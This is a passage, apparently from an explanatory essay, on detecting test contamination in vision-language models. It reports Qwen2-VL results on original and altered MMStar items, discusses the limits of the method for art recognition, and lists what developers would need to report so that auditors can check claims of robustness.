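A model that memorised the original tends to give the old answer on the altered items, so its accuracy falls, while a model that uses the picture in front of it should do at least as well as before.

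To test the method, Park and colleagues trained two open models on the test questions. These results are for one of them, Qwen2-VL, on the MMStar test.

| Version | Original items | Altered items |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on the test | 62.02% | 78.18% |
| Trained on it once | 89.90% | 60.40% |
| Trained on it three times | 98.99% | 55.96% |

The method clearly separated the versions that had trained on the test from the one that had not, while several older methods gave inconsistent results. However, the contaminated versions had all been fine-tuned on the whole test, and a few copies among billions of pretraining images would probably leave a much fainter trace. The clean model also scored 16 points higher on the altered items than on the originals, so slight memorisation might reduce that gain without producing the drop that the method looks for.

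A larger problem for art is that the method can detect only sample contamination. Suppose someone redraws a test sketch of a dog as a sketch of a cat. A model that memorised the first sketch might still answer "dog". A model that trained on thousands of other sketches of cats would answer "cat", and so would a model with a fully abstract concept of a cat. The method would find no contamination in either of these last two models, so it can't show whether a model recognises objects in art by abstraction or by having seen art.

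### What a developer would have to report

An outsider could check a claim of robustness if the developer reported the relevant details of both the training data and the tests. How much the developer would need to report depends on how broad the claim is.

| Claim | What the developer would have to report |
|---|---|
| The model recognises common kinds of art | Accuracy on each kind separately, after removing misfiled photographs from the tests |
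| It didn't memorise the tests | The number of near copies in every stage of training, and accuracy on the remaining test images |
| It recognises objects in a style it never trained on | An estimate of how many training images have that style, the error rates of the classifier used to find them, and results from models trained with and without them |
| It copes with unfamiliar images in general | The same evidence for several unrelated changes, such as new cameras and new viewpoints, plus accuracy under a stated attack |

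The counts should cover each pairing of object and style. The developer could do the retraining with smaller models than the one it sells, if it also trained matching controls and reported results at several sizes.

All of this can be done without publishing the training images. A large company could repeat the count that Mayilvahanan and colleagues made for LAION-200M with modest effort. An independent auditor could run the classifiers inside the company and publish only the counts and error rates. The auditor could also test the model on drawings in invented styles that the company had never seen.
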